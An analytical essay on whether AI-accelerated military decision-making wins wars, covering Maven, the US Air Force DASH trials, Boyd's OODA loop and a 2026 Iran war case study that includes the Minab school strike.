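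Britain has promised something similar but is at an earlier stage. Its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 announced more than £1 billion for a Digital Targeting Web, due in 2027, to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. For example, a ship might detect a threat that an aircraft or cyber unit then deals with. The plan explicitly aims to speed up decisions, but the funding and delivery date show only that Britain intends to build the system.

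### What outsiders can compare

These countries are too secretive to rank by decision speed. None has published both how long its commanders took to decide and how many mistakes they made, before and after they got AI. The extent of Chinese deployment is a state secret, and Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records but could not establish whether companies had built all the products, according to The Jerusalem Post. The United States looks furthest ahead partly because it discloses more. Comparing stages of use is safer, although "in use" can mean a few enthusiastic units or a whole army.

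| State | System | Stage of use | Role left to humans | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Maven | In every combatant command; used in war | Commanders approve targets | Good on spread, poor on errors |
| China | Decision-support tools, some built on DeepSeek | Trials and exercises; some reported use by units | Commanders decide, according to official press | Poor; mostly purchase requests and vendors' claims |
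| Ukraine | Delta; drones that finish an attack without a link | Used in war | Pilots choose targets for the drones | Good on use; hit rates are estimates |
| Russia | V2U drone | Used in war | Reportedly none after launch | Weak; mainly Ukrainian intelligence |
| Israel | Gospel and Lavender | Used in war | Officers approve; depth of review disputed | Officers' accounts that the military disputes |
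| NATO | Its own version of Maven | Declared fully operational; used in exercises | Commanders and governments decide | Official announcements |
| Britain | Digital Targeting Web | In development, due 2027 | Policy requires "context-appropriate" human involvement | Plans and budgets only |

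## Does deciding faster win battles?

Faster decisions can win a battle when a target would otherwise escape, or a missile would land, before people decided what to do. In most operations, though, forces also spend hours moving, loading and waiting, so even a huge gain in decision speed raises tempo only modestly. In experiments, AI has drafted plans far faster than officers could, and sometimes the plans were better. But drafting is a small part of an operation, and the best result came from a tool whose developers had cleaned the data first.

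### Boyd's OODA loop

John Boyd, an American fighter pilot, contributed most to the argument for speed. After retiring in 1975, he spent years reading military history to find out why some forces beat others. He presented his answer in a briefing that he kept revising and never turned into a book. Air University Press published 327 of his slides in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), 21 years after his death.

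Boyd started from air combat. A pilot observes another plane, orients himself by working out what it is doing and what that means for him, decides on a manoeuvre, and acts. The manoeuvre changes the situation, so he has to observe again. In the Korean War, the American F-86 did well against the MiG-15, although the MiG could climb faster. A common explanation is that the F-86's pilot could see more from his cockpit and switch between manoeuvres more quickly, so the MiG's pilot was reacting to turns the F-86 had already finished.

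Boyd applied the same reasoning to armies, citing Germany's defeat of France in 1940 as one example. Suppose a column of tanks moves to a new position every hour, while the defending general needs three hours to collect reports, choose a response and shift his reserves. At noon he learns that the tanks have reached a bridge. His reserves get there at three, but the tanks left at one and have since cut the road behind him. His next order will also be out of date. Boyd called this getting inside the adversary's loop. He expected the slower side to lose track of events, overreact to some moves, miss others and fall into confusion, perhaps while it still had most of its troops. Boyd also wanted to slow the enemy's loop by distorting what he saw and obstructing what he did.

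Of the four steps in his loop, Boyd gave most weight to orientation, the picture of the world that a person builds from experience, culture and new information, because it affects what people notice as well as what they decide. People who quote him often treat the steps as equal and the loop as a race. His editor, Grant Hammond, says that rapidity, as Boyd meant it, includes knowing when to slow down.

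Spinney, one of Boyd's closest associates, uses D-Day in *Speed versus Quickness* to show how a slower side can still be inside its enemy's loop. For months before June 1944, the Allies fed the Germans false signs of a landing at the Pas-de-Calais, including a phony army under General Patton, and read German codes to check whether the deception was working. In Spinney's account, German troops had the faster loops in tactical fighting, but Hitler held back his tank reserves long enough for the Allies to secure a beachhead in Normandy. If the German headquarters had decided faster but held the same beliefs, it would only have defended Calais sooner. Six months later the Germans surprised the Allies in the Battle of the Bulge, having organised the offensive over telephone lines that the codebreakers could not intercept.

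Boyd's ideas influenced a 1989 military manual and then network-centric warfare, the effort to link forces by computer, according to HCSS's *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (2025). His historical evidence is suggestive at best, because he drew many of his cases from famous victories in which the winners usually had other advantages. For example, many F-86 pilots were better trained than their opponents, so we can't tell from the kill ratio how much the quick manoeuvres contributed.

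### What advocates claim now

The American military has adopted the simpler version of Boyd's idea. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, an official account of a 2026 experiment, starts from the premise that American forces "must make decisions faster than any adversary". Elise Annett, a research fellow at the National Defense University, expects differences in decision-making ability, including speed, to be decisive. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026), she argues that the side that decides first can narrow its opponent's choices. For example, a fleet that reaches the only sheltered anchorage first leaves its rival to choose among exposed ones.

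Speed also lets a force hit targets that would otherwise get away. Watson argues in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* that shorter targeting cycles leave an enemy less chance to adapt, even if the weapons are no more powerful than before. Suppose a missile launcher stays in the open for 50 minutes. A force that takes an hour from detection to impact will never hit it, however good its missiles are, while one that takes 40 minutes has ten minutes to spare and a good chance of hitting it.

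Faster decisions may also let a small force do the work of a large one. Ten artillery batteries that each complete an attack cycle in an hour can make as many attacks in a day as twenty that each need two hours, if they have enough shells. Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) gives the historical example of the Dowding System, which directed British fighters in 1940. Staff in an underground room combined radar reports into one picture, which headquarters used to send up Spitfires at the right time and in the right direction, since they carried little fuel. Without the system, Britain would have needed many more planes to keep patrols in the air. It is a good example, though much of the gain came from radar and from sharing information rather than from faster decisions, as it does with Maven.

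Scale AI sells agents to the Pentagon, so it has a commercial reason to call speed to decision "a weapons system of its own". It compares decision advantage to a chess game in which one player makes three moves for every one by the opponent. This treats a decision as if it were a move, but a general who thinks three times as fast still has to wait for his tanks to arrive. In real chess, thinking faster gives a player more time to find a good move, not extra moves.

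### How much faster the whole cycle gets

A formula from computing, known as Amdahl's law, shows how much tempo a force gains from a faster decision. If a share p of a cycle becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole cycle becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

In a ten-hour cycle, people might spend four hours analysing and deciding, and six hours flying, loading and waiting for satellite passes. The share of the cycle that AI can speed up, p, is then 0.4. If AI makes that work 100 times faster, the four hours shrink to 2.4 minutes and the whole cycle takes 6.04 hours, which is about 1.7 times as fast. An infinitely fast computer would do hardly any better, because the other six hours would remain.

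| Analysis and deciding become | Gain if they take 40% of the cycle | Gain if they take 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 10 times faster | 1.6 times | 9 times |
| 100 times faster | 1.7 times | 50 times |
| Instant | 1.7 times | 100 times |

The last column is closer to cyber defence. Suppose an analyst takes 99 minutes to work out that an intruder is on the network, and software takes one minute to cut off the infected machines. Making the analysis 100 times faster reduces the total from 100 minutes to about two, a 50-fold gain. If the agent then has to wait five minutes for a person's approval, the total is about seven minutes and the gain falls to 14-fold. The pressure to remove people from the decision is therefore much stronger in cyber defence than in an operation that depends on lorries.

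Decisions in missile defence also have a deadline. Suppose a missile will hit a ship in 40 seconds and an interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach it. A crew that takes 30 seconds to decide loses the ship, while software that takes two seconds may save it, even though the full cycle is only 2.3 times faster (22 seconds instead of 50). The formula therefore understates the value of speed when the deadline falls between the old and new times, and overstates it when both times meet the deadline or both miss it.

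It also covers only how long one cycle takes and leaves out how many a force can run at once. A planning cell that spends four hours on each target, one at a time, can process six a day. If it becomes 100 times faster, it can process 600, although each strike still takes 6.04 hours from start to finish. This may be why Maven's savings in labour look so much larger than its savings in time. But a force with enough aircraft for 20 strikes can use few of those 600 plans.

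### The DASH trials

The US Air Force's three DASH trials (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), held in Las Vegas in 2025, are the most useful public experiments on both the speed and quality of decisions. Companies built planning tools in about two weeks, and the Air Force compared the results with those of people working without them. ExecutiveGov (2025) reported the organisers' claim that machine support in the first trial cut decision time and improved decision quality. The Air Force reported a sevenfold speed-up, with no more mistakes than people made.

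The second trial covered one step of the kill chain, matching weapons to targets. Staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, or about 400 times as many per minute, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But Major General Robert Claude said that not all the plans would have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, so catching them would take some expertise. If an officer needs a minute to check each plan, producing and checking all ten takes just over ten minutes, which removes most of the time saved.

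The Air Force's account is more favourable. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts could be right, since the people presumably made mistakes too. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, some 300 per problem, far more than a commander could read. Henley also reports that in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. This supports the general's view that two weeks was too short to build in all the checks, but it also means a small oversight had made at least a fifth of those recommendations invalid.

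In the third trial, in September 2025, American, British and Canadian personnel worked on problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. They typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options were workable. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options were workable, according to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

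Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, gave several reasons for caution about the results in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the participants under stress and given them unfamiliar problems. Most had trained for air operations, and one had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents beforehand, and people tended to forget the material under pressure, while the best software retained it. The company behind the 97 percent figure had also reworked all the spreadsheets and text so that its tool could read them. In a war, somebody would have to repeat that work whenever the data changed, which would add to the time taken to reach a decision.

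The 97 percent figure is for the best of several tools, while the 48 percent figure is for people in general. It would be fairer to compare the average tool with the average team, or the best tool with the best team. Even so, the 49-point gap is large, and the trial is good evidence that software can help people who face an unfamiliar problem and many documents, as they might in a crisis.

The result is weaker evidence that the whole operation would go faster. In the Air Force's model, generating options is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. If every step took the same time, making this one instant would cut planning time by only about 8 percent. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. The published scores also rate plans, not battles, so they can't show whether producing a workable plan in one minute instead of 19 would have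 turned a defeat into a victory.

Later trials have not filled the gap. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early results from a larger experiment in May 2026 showed significantly faster decisions, but the analysis was still under way. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no times or error rates for the latest DASH trial. In the same article, Ohlund says that the future of battle management is not just about faster reactions, and that the trials are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would be a harder test for the software.

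### Cheaper prediction, more valuable judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay explain why ambiguous problems matter. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, which correspond roughly to Boyd's four steps. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a launcher. Judgement means deciding what matters, such as whether destroying the launcher is worth the risk to a nearby village.

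Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that when AI makes prediction easier, good data and judgement are in greater demand. If a system flags ten times as many launchers, a commander has ten times as many decisions to make about the risk to nearby villages. He can settle some of these in advance with a rule, such as never firing within 500 metres of a house, which the system can then apply everywhere. But he can't write a rule for every case, and enemies learn to park launchers beside houses to avoid being hit.

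Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by whether the data is plentiful and the judgement easy to specify.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goal** | Machines do well, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as in targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

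The third DASH trial fits this scheme even though the problems were new to the participants. The organisers stated the commander's intent and supplied figures for how likely each weapon was to work, which an enemy would not provide. The software therefore had clean data and a fairly clear goal, the conditions in which Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to do well.

Their argument predates language models that can draft plans, weigh options and explain their reasons, so the line between prediction and judgement is now less clear. A current model can give a sensible assessment of the village. But a commander still has to answer for the choice, and a government still has to decide what it is fighting for. That part of judgement is a matter of authority, and it would remain with people even if the models' assessments were excellent.

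*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) concludes that wars fought with AI will involve much uncertainty, organisational friction and controversy. *The More Dismal Science* (Lindsay, 2024) adds that AI may make it harder to coordinate different kinds of forces, and that better tactics do not necessarily improve strategy. It notes that the American military, though highly advanced, failed to win decisively in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. This is reason to doubt that quick decisions will bring quick victories, but it doesn't show that a slower force would have done better in any particular battle.

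### Errors and traps

Speed can also multiply mistakes. Suppose a software update makes a system mistake a common type of crane for a missile launcher, and analysts need six hours to notice. A force that attacks two cranes an hour will have hit 12 by then, while a force using the same software to attack 20 an hour will have hit 120. Mackiewicz (2026) warns in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* that such errors spread through the targeting cycle when people trust tools more than their tested reliability justifies. Watson, who favours faster decisions, agrees that small errors in data can cascade quickly across connected networks.

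An enemy can also exploit a quick reaction. If a battery fires at every suspicious blip within two seconds, its opponent can send 40 cheap decoys to empty the battery's launchers before the real attack. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect an intelligent enemy to change whatever problem the AI has learned to solve, or to corrupt the data it learns from. A slower staff might wait for a second source and notice the trick, but extra time doesn't guarantee that. The Germans had months to think about where the Allies would land and still got it wrong.

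JAPCC's *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, an essay from a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, argues that discussion of the loop focuses too much on speed and too little on the quality of decisions and how well people and machines work together. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, suggests measures other than speed, including whether a system makes the battlefield easier to understand, supports sound reasoning under uncertainty and helps people learn from results. A system that labelled a truck "launcher, 60 percent" and showed why would do better on these measures than one that only drew a box around the truck half a second sooner.

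### What advocates reply

Advocates can answer that people make plenty of mistakes without AI, citing the 48 percent in the third DASH trial, and that a late decision can be a mistake too. They also argue that a commander can spend the time saved on thinking. Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian who took part in that trial, said that AI could free up time for the human side of war. In the second trial, an officer who received ten plans after eight seconds could have spent nearly 16 minutes correcting the best one and still finished as early as the staff without AI. This reply is persuasive, but it supports using AI to make better decisions rather than faster ones. It also depends on the officer's superiors letting him use the 16 minutes, and they may refuse if they fear that the enemy will strike first.

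Scale AI accepts that commanders must not hand their authority to a "black box" and calls for testing, which it also sells, in realistic conditions with opponents trying to break the system. It also wants people to supervise from "on the loop" instead of approving each step, because approvals cause delay. These aims conflict, because testing can only show how a system copes with tricks the testers thought of, and a person who approves each strike has some chance of noticing a new one.

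Annett would vary the amount of human control with the situation. People would approve decisions that commit a country to fight or risk escalation, and supervise machines when speed matters more. She also calls for measures of decision quality, so she and the critics agree more than their language suggests. The difficulty is telling the two kinds of decision apart. A radar contact near a border might call for an instant defensive shot, or it might be an airliner, and the officer must know which before choosing how much time to take.

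### When speed helps

Faster decisions help most when deciding takes up much of the cycle, or when the time saved lets a force meet a deadline it would otherwise miss. The force also needs weapons, fuel and people ready to act on the decision. In the brigade fuel example, adding five tankers helped more than all the agents did.

Deciding faster helps only if the data is good enough, and hard enough to fake, that a quick look is nearly as reliable as a long one. Commanders also need to be able to say in advance what they want. A missile flying straight at a warship in an empty sea comes close to meeting both conditions, since its path is hard to disguise and nobody needs to debate whether to stop it. Mistakes matter less when people can reverse them, for example by reconnecting a computer that an agent wrongly cut off, or when the force can find out what went wrong before it repeats the error.

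Hunting a militia leader in a city fails most of these tests, even though he may be in view for only five minutes. The analysts may be watching the wrong man or a double, and the harm to people next door is hard to judge in advance. Deciding faster makes the force more likely to kill him before he leaves, but also more likely to kill someone else.

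## What did the 2026 Iran war show about speed and victory?

With help from Maven, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and about 13,000 in under six weeks. Nine months after the first strikes, Iran's government is still in power, tankers still come under attack near the Strait of Hormuz, and there is no peace agreement. The war is good evidence that a high rate of strikes is not enough to win. It is weaker evidence about AI, because much of the pace probably came from target lists planners had drawn up in advance and from an enemy that could do little to stop American aircraft.

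### From February to December

The main American operation, Epic Fury, began on 28 February and ended with a ceasefire on 8 April, 40 days counting both dates. Central Command's strike total covers only 38 days. Most of the dates below come from *Timeline* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | The US and Israel attack and kill Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader; Iran fires at Israel and American bases |
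| 3 March | An Iranian naval commander claims full control of the Strait of Hormuz, the tanker route out of the Persian Gulf |
| 8 April | The US and Iran agree to a two-week ceasefire, which the US later extends indefinitely on its own |
| 12 April | After talks fail in Pakistan, President Trump announces a naval blockade |
| 18 June | The two sides sign a memorandum that allows 60 days to reach a final deal |
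| 8 July | After new exchanges of strikes, Trump says the ceasefire "is over" |
| 24 July | Trump pauses two weeks of strikes around the strait |
| 17 August | The 60 days run out without a deal |
| 4 December | Iran calls its seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable |

The June memorandum ended the blockade, reopened the strait and offered Iran relief from oil sanctions, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026). But Iran had promised only "its best efforts" to keep ships safe. Several times, Iran hit commercial ships, the United States struck back, and Iran then attacked American allies in the Gulf. In July the American strikes grew heavier and the truce collapsed.

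Since then the two sides have kept exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in March. The United States has restored its blockade and had turned away at least 163 vessels by 4 December, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Central Command also says it has guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf in recent months. So ships can use the strait with an escort, but it is still dangerous. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) counted five attacks on tankers in the region between 4 and 6 December.

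Politicians set the pace for much of the war. On 21 March Trump threatened to attack Iran's energy plants unless it reopened the strait within 48 hours, then postponed the attack twice, by a total of 15 days. Iran took about two weeks to reject an American peace plan, and targeting software could not have shortened that wait or Trump's postponements.

### How much of the pace came from AI?

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that AI had cut processes that took hours or days to seconds. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by an Air Force officer, quotes him and treats the war as a demonstration of what such systems can do. It attributes the 13,000 targets to American forces alone, but Boot, in *The Iran War's Hard Lessons*, attributes them to the United States and Israel together. If Boot is right, the American total was lower and is weaker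 evidence of what Maven can do.

The American-led coalition struck more than 150 targets in the first 24 hours of the 1991 Gulf War, according to Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*. The first day's strikes in Iran hit nearly seven times as many. Some of that increase came from better weapons. Most bombs in 1991 were unguided, so planners often sent several aircraft against a target that one guided bomb can now destroy. The United States and Israel also chose the date of the attack, so their staffs could prepare fixed targets weeks ahead.

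The strike rate also fell after the first day. If American forces hit 1,000 targets that day and 13,000 in 38 days, they averaged about 325 a day for the rest of the operation, or about a third of the opening rate. Maven was presumably as fast in the fifth week as on the first day, so something else limited the pace. Just Security points out that munitions, flights and crew endurance are finite. The supply of prepared targets would also have shrunk.

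AI may have mattered more in those later weeks than on the first day. Once the fixed targets were gone, analysts had to find launchers that had moved, which is the kind of work Maven shortens most. Even the lower rate was twice that of the first day in 1991. Measuring AI's share would require knowing how many of the 13,000 targets Maven found first and how long similar staffs took without it. The Pentagon has published neither figure.

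American aircraft could also keep attacking because Iran could rarely shoot them down. Just Security describes American control of the sky as air supremacy, the highest level in Air Force doctrine. A staff that made decisions just as quickly but faced strong air defences would have had to attack those defences first or fire scarce long-range missiles.

The best example of useful speed is the delivery of warnings to pilots, which has little to do with choosing targets. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, said that AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 500 kilometres an hour covers about 170 to 250 kilometres in 20 to 30 minutes, so a warning about a missile battery under the old system might often have arrived after the aircraft had flown past it. Faster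 delivery gives the pilot more time to decide. Conley's figures don't show how many aircraft the warnings saved.

Quick warnings don't prevent every mistake. On 4 December an American F-16 pilot had to eject near the strait because of "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment. The command did not say whether AI was involved.

### What the strikes achieved

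The campaign did enormous damage to Iran's forces with fairly few American deaths. Thirteen American service members died in the first 40 days and more than 380 were wounded, according to FDD's Long War Journal's *How to assess America's 40 days of war against Iran* (2026). Iran's missile launches also fell sharply in the first week. That supports the argument for speed, since launchers destroyed early can't be used later in the war.

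But a good deal survived. The table combines that assessment with figures from *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026). Most of the estimates come from American or Israeli officials, and bombed tunnels are hard to inspect from the air.

| Iranian forces | Reported damage | What may have survived |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | More than 450 storage sites struck | 1,000 to 1,200 of about 2,500 |
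| Missile launchers | About 380 lost or unusable | About 100 of 480 |
| Attack drones | About 800 storage sites struck | Up to half |
| Regular navy | 90 percent of the fleet sunk | No major warships |
| Revolutionary Guard's small attack boats | Half sunk | Half |
| Air defences | About 80 percent destroyed | About 20 percent |

Iran didn't need most of these weapons to threaten shipping. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in April that American forces had destroyed more than 95 percent of Iran's naval mines. If Iran began with the 5,000 that American intelligence estimated in 2019, it could still have had up to 250. CBS News' *CENTCOM chief tells senators Iran's hold on Strait of Hormuz has weakened* reports that in May Cooper gave a larger starting stock of 8,000 and said more than 90 percent were gone. That would leave up to 800. A shipping company may refuse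 to send a tanker through if it fears even one mine. Just Security argues that Iran's whole strategy at sea depends less on the size of the threat than on its credibility.

This is why 13,000 strikes could each succeed and still leave the strait unsafe. Destroying 90 percent of an air force nearly ends the danger from it, but insurers may still consider the strait too dangerous if 10 percent of the mines remain.

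The strait was open when the war began. Shuker and Milburn cite two officials familiar with the early planning, who said the administration had underestimated Iran's willingness to close it and could probably have prevented the closure by putting naval forces there first. American planners had known about the danger for decades and had months to think about it. If the officials are right, the most damaging mistake of the war was made without time pressure.

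Munitions ran low too. The United States fired more than 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles and the Army's entire stock of PrSM, a new ground-launched missile, according to Boot. In the first 16 days, American and allied forces fired more than 1,700 Patriot interceptors, which shoot down missiles and drones. A Patriot costs $3.4 million and an Iranian Shahed drone about $35,000, so firing a Patriot at a Shahed costs the defender nearly 100 times what the drone costs the attacker. Ynet's *US faces 4-year missile rebuild as Iran nuclear sites remain possible targets* (2026) reported in July that stocks would take four years to recover.

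Faster targeting can make such a shortage arrive sooner. Suppose a force has 1,000 long-range missiles, finds 20 worthwhile targets a day, and fires one missile at each. Its missiles last 50 days. If better software finds 50 targets a day and commanders fire at all of them, the missiles last 20 days. The faster pace makes sense if the war ends in three weeks, but not if it lasts nine months and another enemy is watching. In August, senior commanders warned that the long campaign was weakening American readiness in Europe and Asia, according to Ynet's *'Too much, for too long'* (2026).

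By July the Americans were also short of useful targets around the strait. Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026) reported that Cooper had told Washington that the designated targets there were mostly exhausted and that there was no point in continuing the strikes. Cooper was referring to a two-week campaign around the strait, though people have since quoted him as if the United States had run out of targets in all of Iran. He noted that 20 percent of the targets designated for Epic Fury had not been struck. If the 13,000 targets struck were the other 80 percent, about 3,250 were left.

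His advice is still a problem for the argument for speed. He believed that two weeks of strikes had significantly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships, but he wanted to stop because he expected further strikes to achieve little. A system that produced another 1,000 targets an hour would not have helped him. Caine separately warned that a shortage of interceptors could leave American troops and allies exposed. Both men's advice influenced Trump's decision to pause.

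### Pace and victory

Cooper maintains that the military met its objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power abroad. Whether he is right depends on whether the aim was to destroy Iran's capabilities or to degrade them. In April, Caine described the task as to "destroy" Iran's missile and drone capabilities, its navy and its arms industry. By May, Cooper was telling senators that the aim had been to "significantly degrade" Iran's military capabilities. The campaign clearly did significantly degrade them, but FDD's Long War Journal concludes that it fell short of the destruction Caine described, which was probably never realistic. The journal belongs to a think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, so it had no obvious reason to play down the campaign's success.

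The war exposed a deeper mistake, according to Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory". He said targeting systems help a force hit as many valuable targets as possible, but don't address whether hitting them will bring strategic success. Boot quotes James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, making a similar point: "Targetry never makes up for a lack of strategy." Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, places the war in a longer series of failures by strategic air power, which this time used AI.

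Cooper and Feldstein can both be right. Good software can help an admiral carry out orders to sink a navy and wreck missile factories sooner, while the president still fails to get what he wanted from the war. Faster staff work is little help when the goal keeps changing. Trump wanted unconditional surrender at one point, and American officials also talked of a new government and an end to Iran's nuclear programme. Axios' *With Iran ceasefire "over," Trump shifts to battle for Hormuz* (2026) described how the war had turned by July into an open-ended fight over the strait.

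Boyd's theory predicts that the slower side will become confused and fall apart. Just Security judges that the opening attack got inside Iran's OODA loop, but that the United States had no follow-up operation ready to exploit the confusion. In 2003, by contrast, early strikes on Iraq's leaders helped the coalition attack the Republican Guard before it could recover. In Iran the advantage soon faded. Later in the war, the United States repeatedly bombed for a while and then paused, which gave the Iranians time to recover and adapt.

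Iran had also prepared for the loss of its leaders. Since 2005 it had developed a system its planners call the mosaic defence, in which local commanders can keep fighting without orders from the capital. Killing the supreme leader therefore disrupts one decision cycle while dozens of others continue. Some central control also survived. On 7 April, Iran hit a petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia and said it was answering strikes on its own petrochemical plants the day before. A one-day response is very slow by Maven's standards, but it was fast enough to do damage.

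Speed may even have weakened the American bargaining position. Threats work because the worst damage is still to come, and Just Security argues that killing Khamenei on the first night used up the strongest threat before any bargaining had begun. The killing also showed his successors that they were fighting for survival, which gave them a reason to endure a great deal. This argument is plausible but easy to overstate, since Trump could still threaten Iran's energy plants three weeks later, and Iran agreed to a ceasefire in April.

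Shuker and Milburn go further and argue that Iran won. They say it wanted only to survive and keep its leverage over the strait, and that the June memorandum gave it money and an end to the blockade in return for very little. But their essay appeared on 14 July, six days after Trump declared the ceasefire over. The United States soon restored the blockade and later added sanctions. Iran has survived, but it hasn't received most of what the memorandum offered. Daily Sabah's *6 months into Iran war, costly stalemate looks most likely endgame* (2026) was more accurate in August when it called stalemate the likely outcome, and the position has changed little since.

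One war cannot show what would have happened if American forces had made decisions more slowly. Without Maven, they might have lost more aircraft and left Iran with more missiles, and the strait would probably have closed anyway. But the war refutes the strongest version of the argument, that the side that decides faster wins. The United States decided much faster than Iran, had almost complete control of the air and was far stronger, and it still did not get what it wanted.

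The Iran war is weaker evidence about wars with different aims. The United States was trying to make Iran's government change its behaviour, which required that government to give in. A navy defending an island against an invasion fleet only has to sink enough ships, even if the invader's government concedes nothing. Deciding an hour sooner could matter a great deal in that kind of war, and the Iran war did not test this. Iran also lacked the air defences and long-range missiles that China could use against American aircraft and headquarters.

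### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites UN and Iranian officials who put the death toll at 168 or more, including over 100 children under 12. O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children.

The school stood less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separated the two by 2016. American intelligence still recorded the building as military, so the information was at least nine years out of date.

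Press reports citing American officials blame the strike on this old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's model Claude was reportedly running inside Maven at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November.

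Two different explanations fit these facts. In the first, a person put the building on a target list years ago, nobody checked it again, and AI had nothing to do with it. In the second, Maven took the old label from a database and presented the school as a valid target, and an officer approved it because the screen looked authoritative. The inquiry could help decide between them by revealing when the school went on the list, who last reviewed it, and whether anyone had a recent image of it. Palantir's statement could be true even under the second explanation, since the software might have worked as designed with a wrong entry.

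Either way, nobody needed to hurry over this target. A launcher in the open may be gone within the hour, but planners have time to get another photograph of a building that has stood in one place for years. The pressure to hurry would have come from the number of targets. A staff preparing 1,000 strikes for one day has less time for each than a staff preparing 150, unless it has more people or starts earlier.

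Slower wars have produced similar disasters. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Investigators blamed mistakes by overwhelmed sailors, who had no AI. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He said AI can speed up such errors if it merely copies the way armed forces already work.

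Software that compared each target's label with recent images might also have caught the error, by detecting the wall, a separate entrance or children in a yard and sending the case back to an analyst. Lewis says that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so companies don't build them. He also thinks checking results after a strike matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision. Those checks would show whether Minab was an isolated case. If one target in 100 rested on equally bad information, American forces would have struck about 130 such targets by early April.

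## Would a lead in speed make a country more powerful, and would it last?

A lead in decision speed would help a country in some military contests, but it probably wouldn't last long on its own. China's best AI models trail the best American ones by only months. The computing capacity, intelligence records and trained staff that turn a good model into faster decisions are harder to copy. The American lead also depends on private companies, and in 2026 one of them, Anthropic, fell out with the Pentagon over how the armed forces could use its model, Claude.

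### Resources and outcomes

A country can have formidable forces and still not get what it wants, as the United States found in Iran. *National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021), a study from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines power as a state's relative ability to achieve what it wants in international affairs. It cites Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the academic study of international relations, who listed nine elements of power, from geography to the quality of government. Later scholars tried to combine such elements into a single score, but the scores predicted badly. Britain was the superpower of its day when it lost its American colonies. In 1938 Japan had about half the population of the United States and a tenth of its economic output, yet it built a navy that could challenge the American one.

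Suppose two countries dispute a reef. One navy needs five minutes to get from a radar contact to an authorised order, and the other needs an hour. The faster navy may win the first encounter. For its speed to be a source of national power, the advantage also has to be scarce, meaning the rival can't buy the same software, and durable, because disputes over reefs can go on for decades. It has to be useful in other contests too, but a five-minute order doesn't help in a tariff negotiation. It also has to change what the rival does, for example by persuading it to keep its ships at home.

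Changing a rival's behaviour is harder with decision speed than with ships. Rivals can see an aircraft carrier in port, but a government has to demonstrate its decision speed before they will fear it, and they can learn from the demonstration what to copy. After the American strikes on Iran, China's main military newspaper urged Chinese forces to adopt AI faster, a change in behaviour that Washington presumably did not want.

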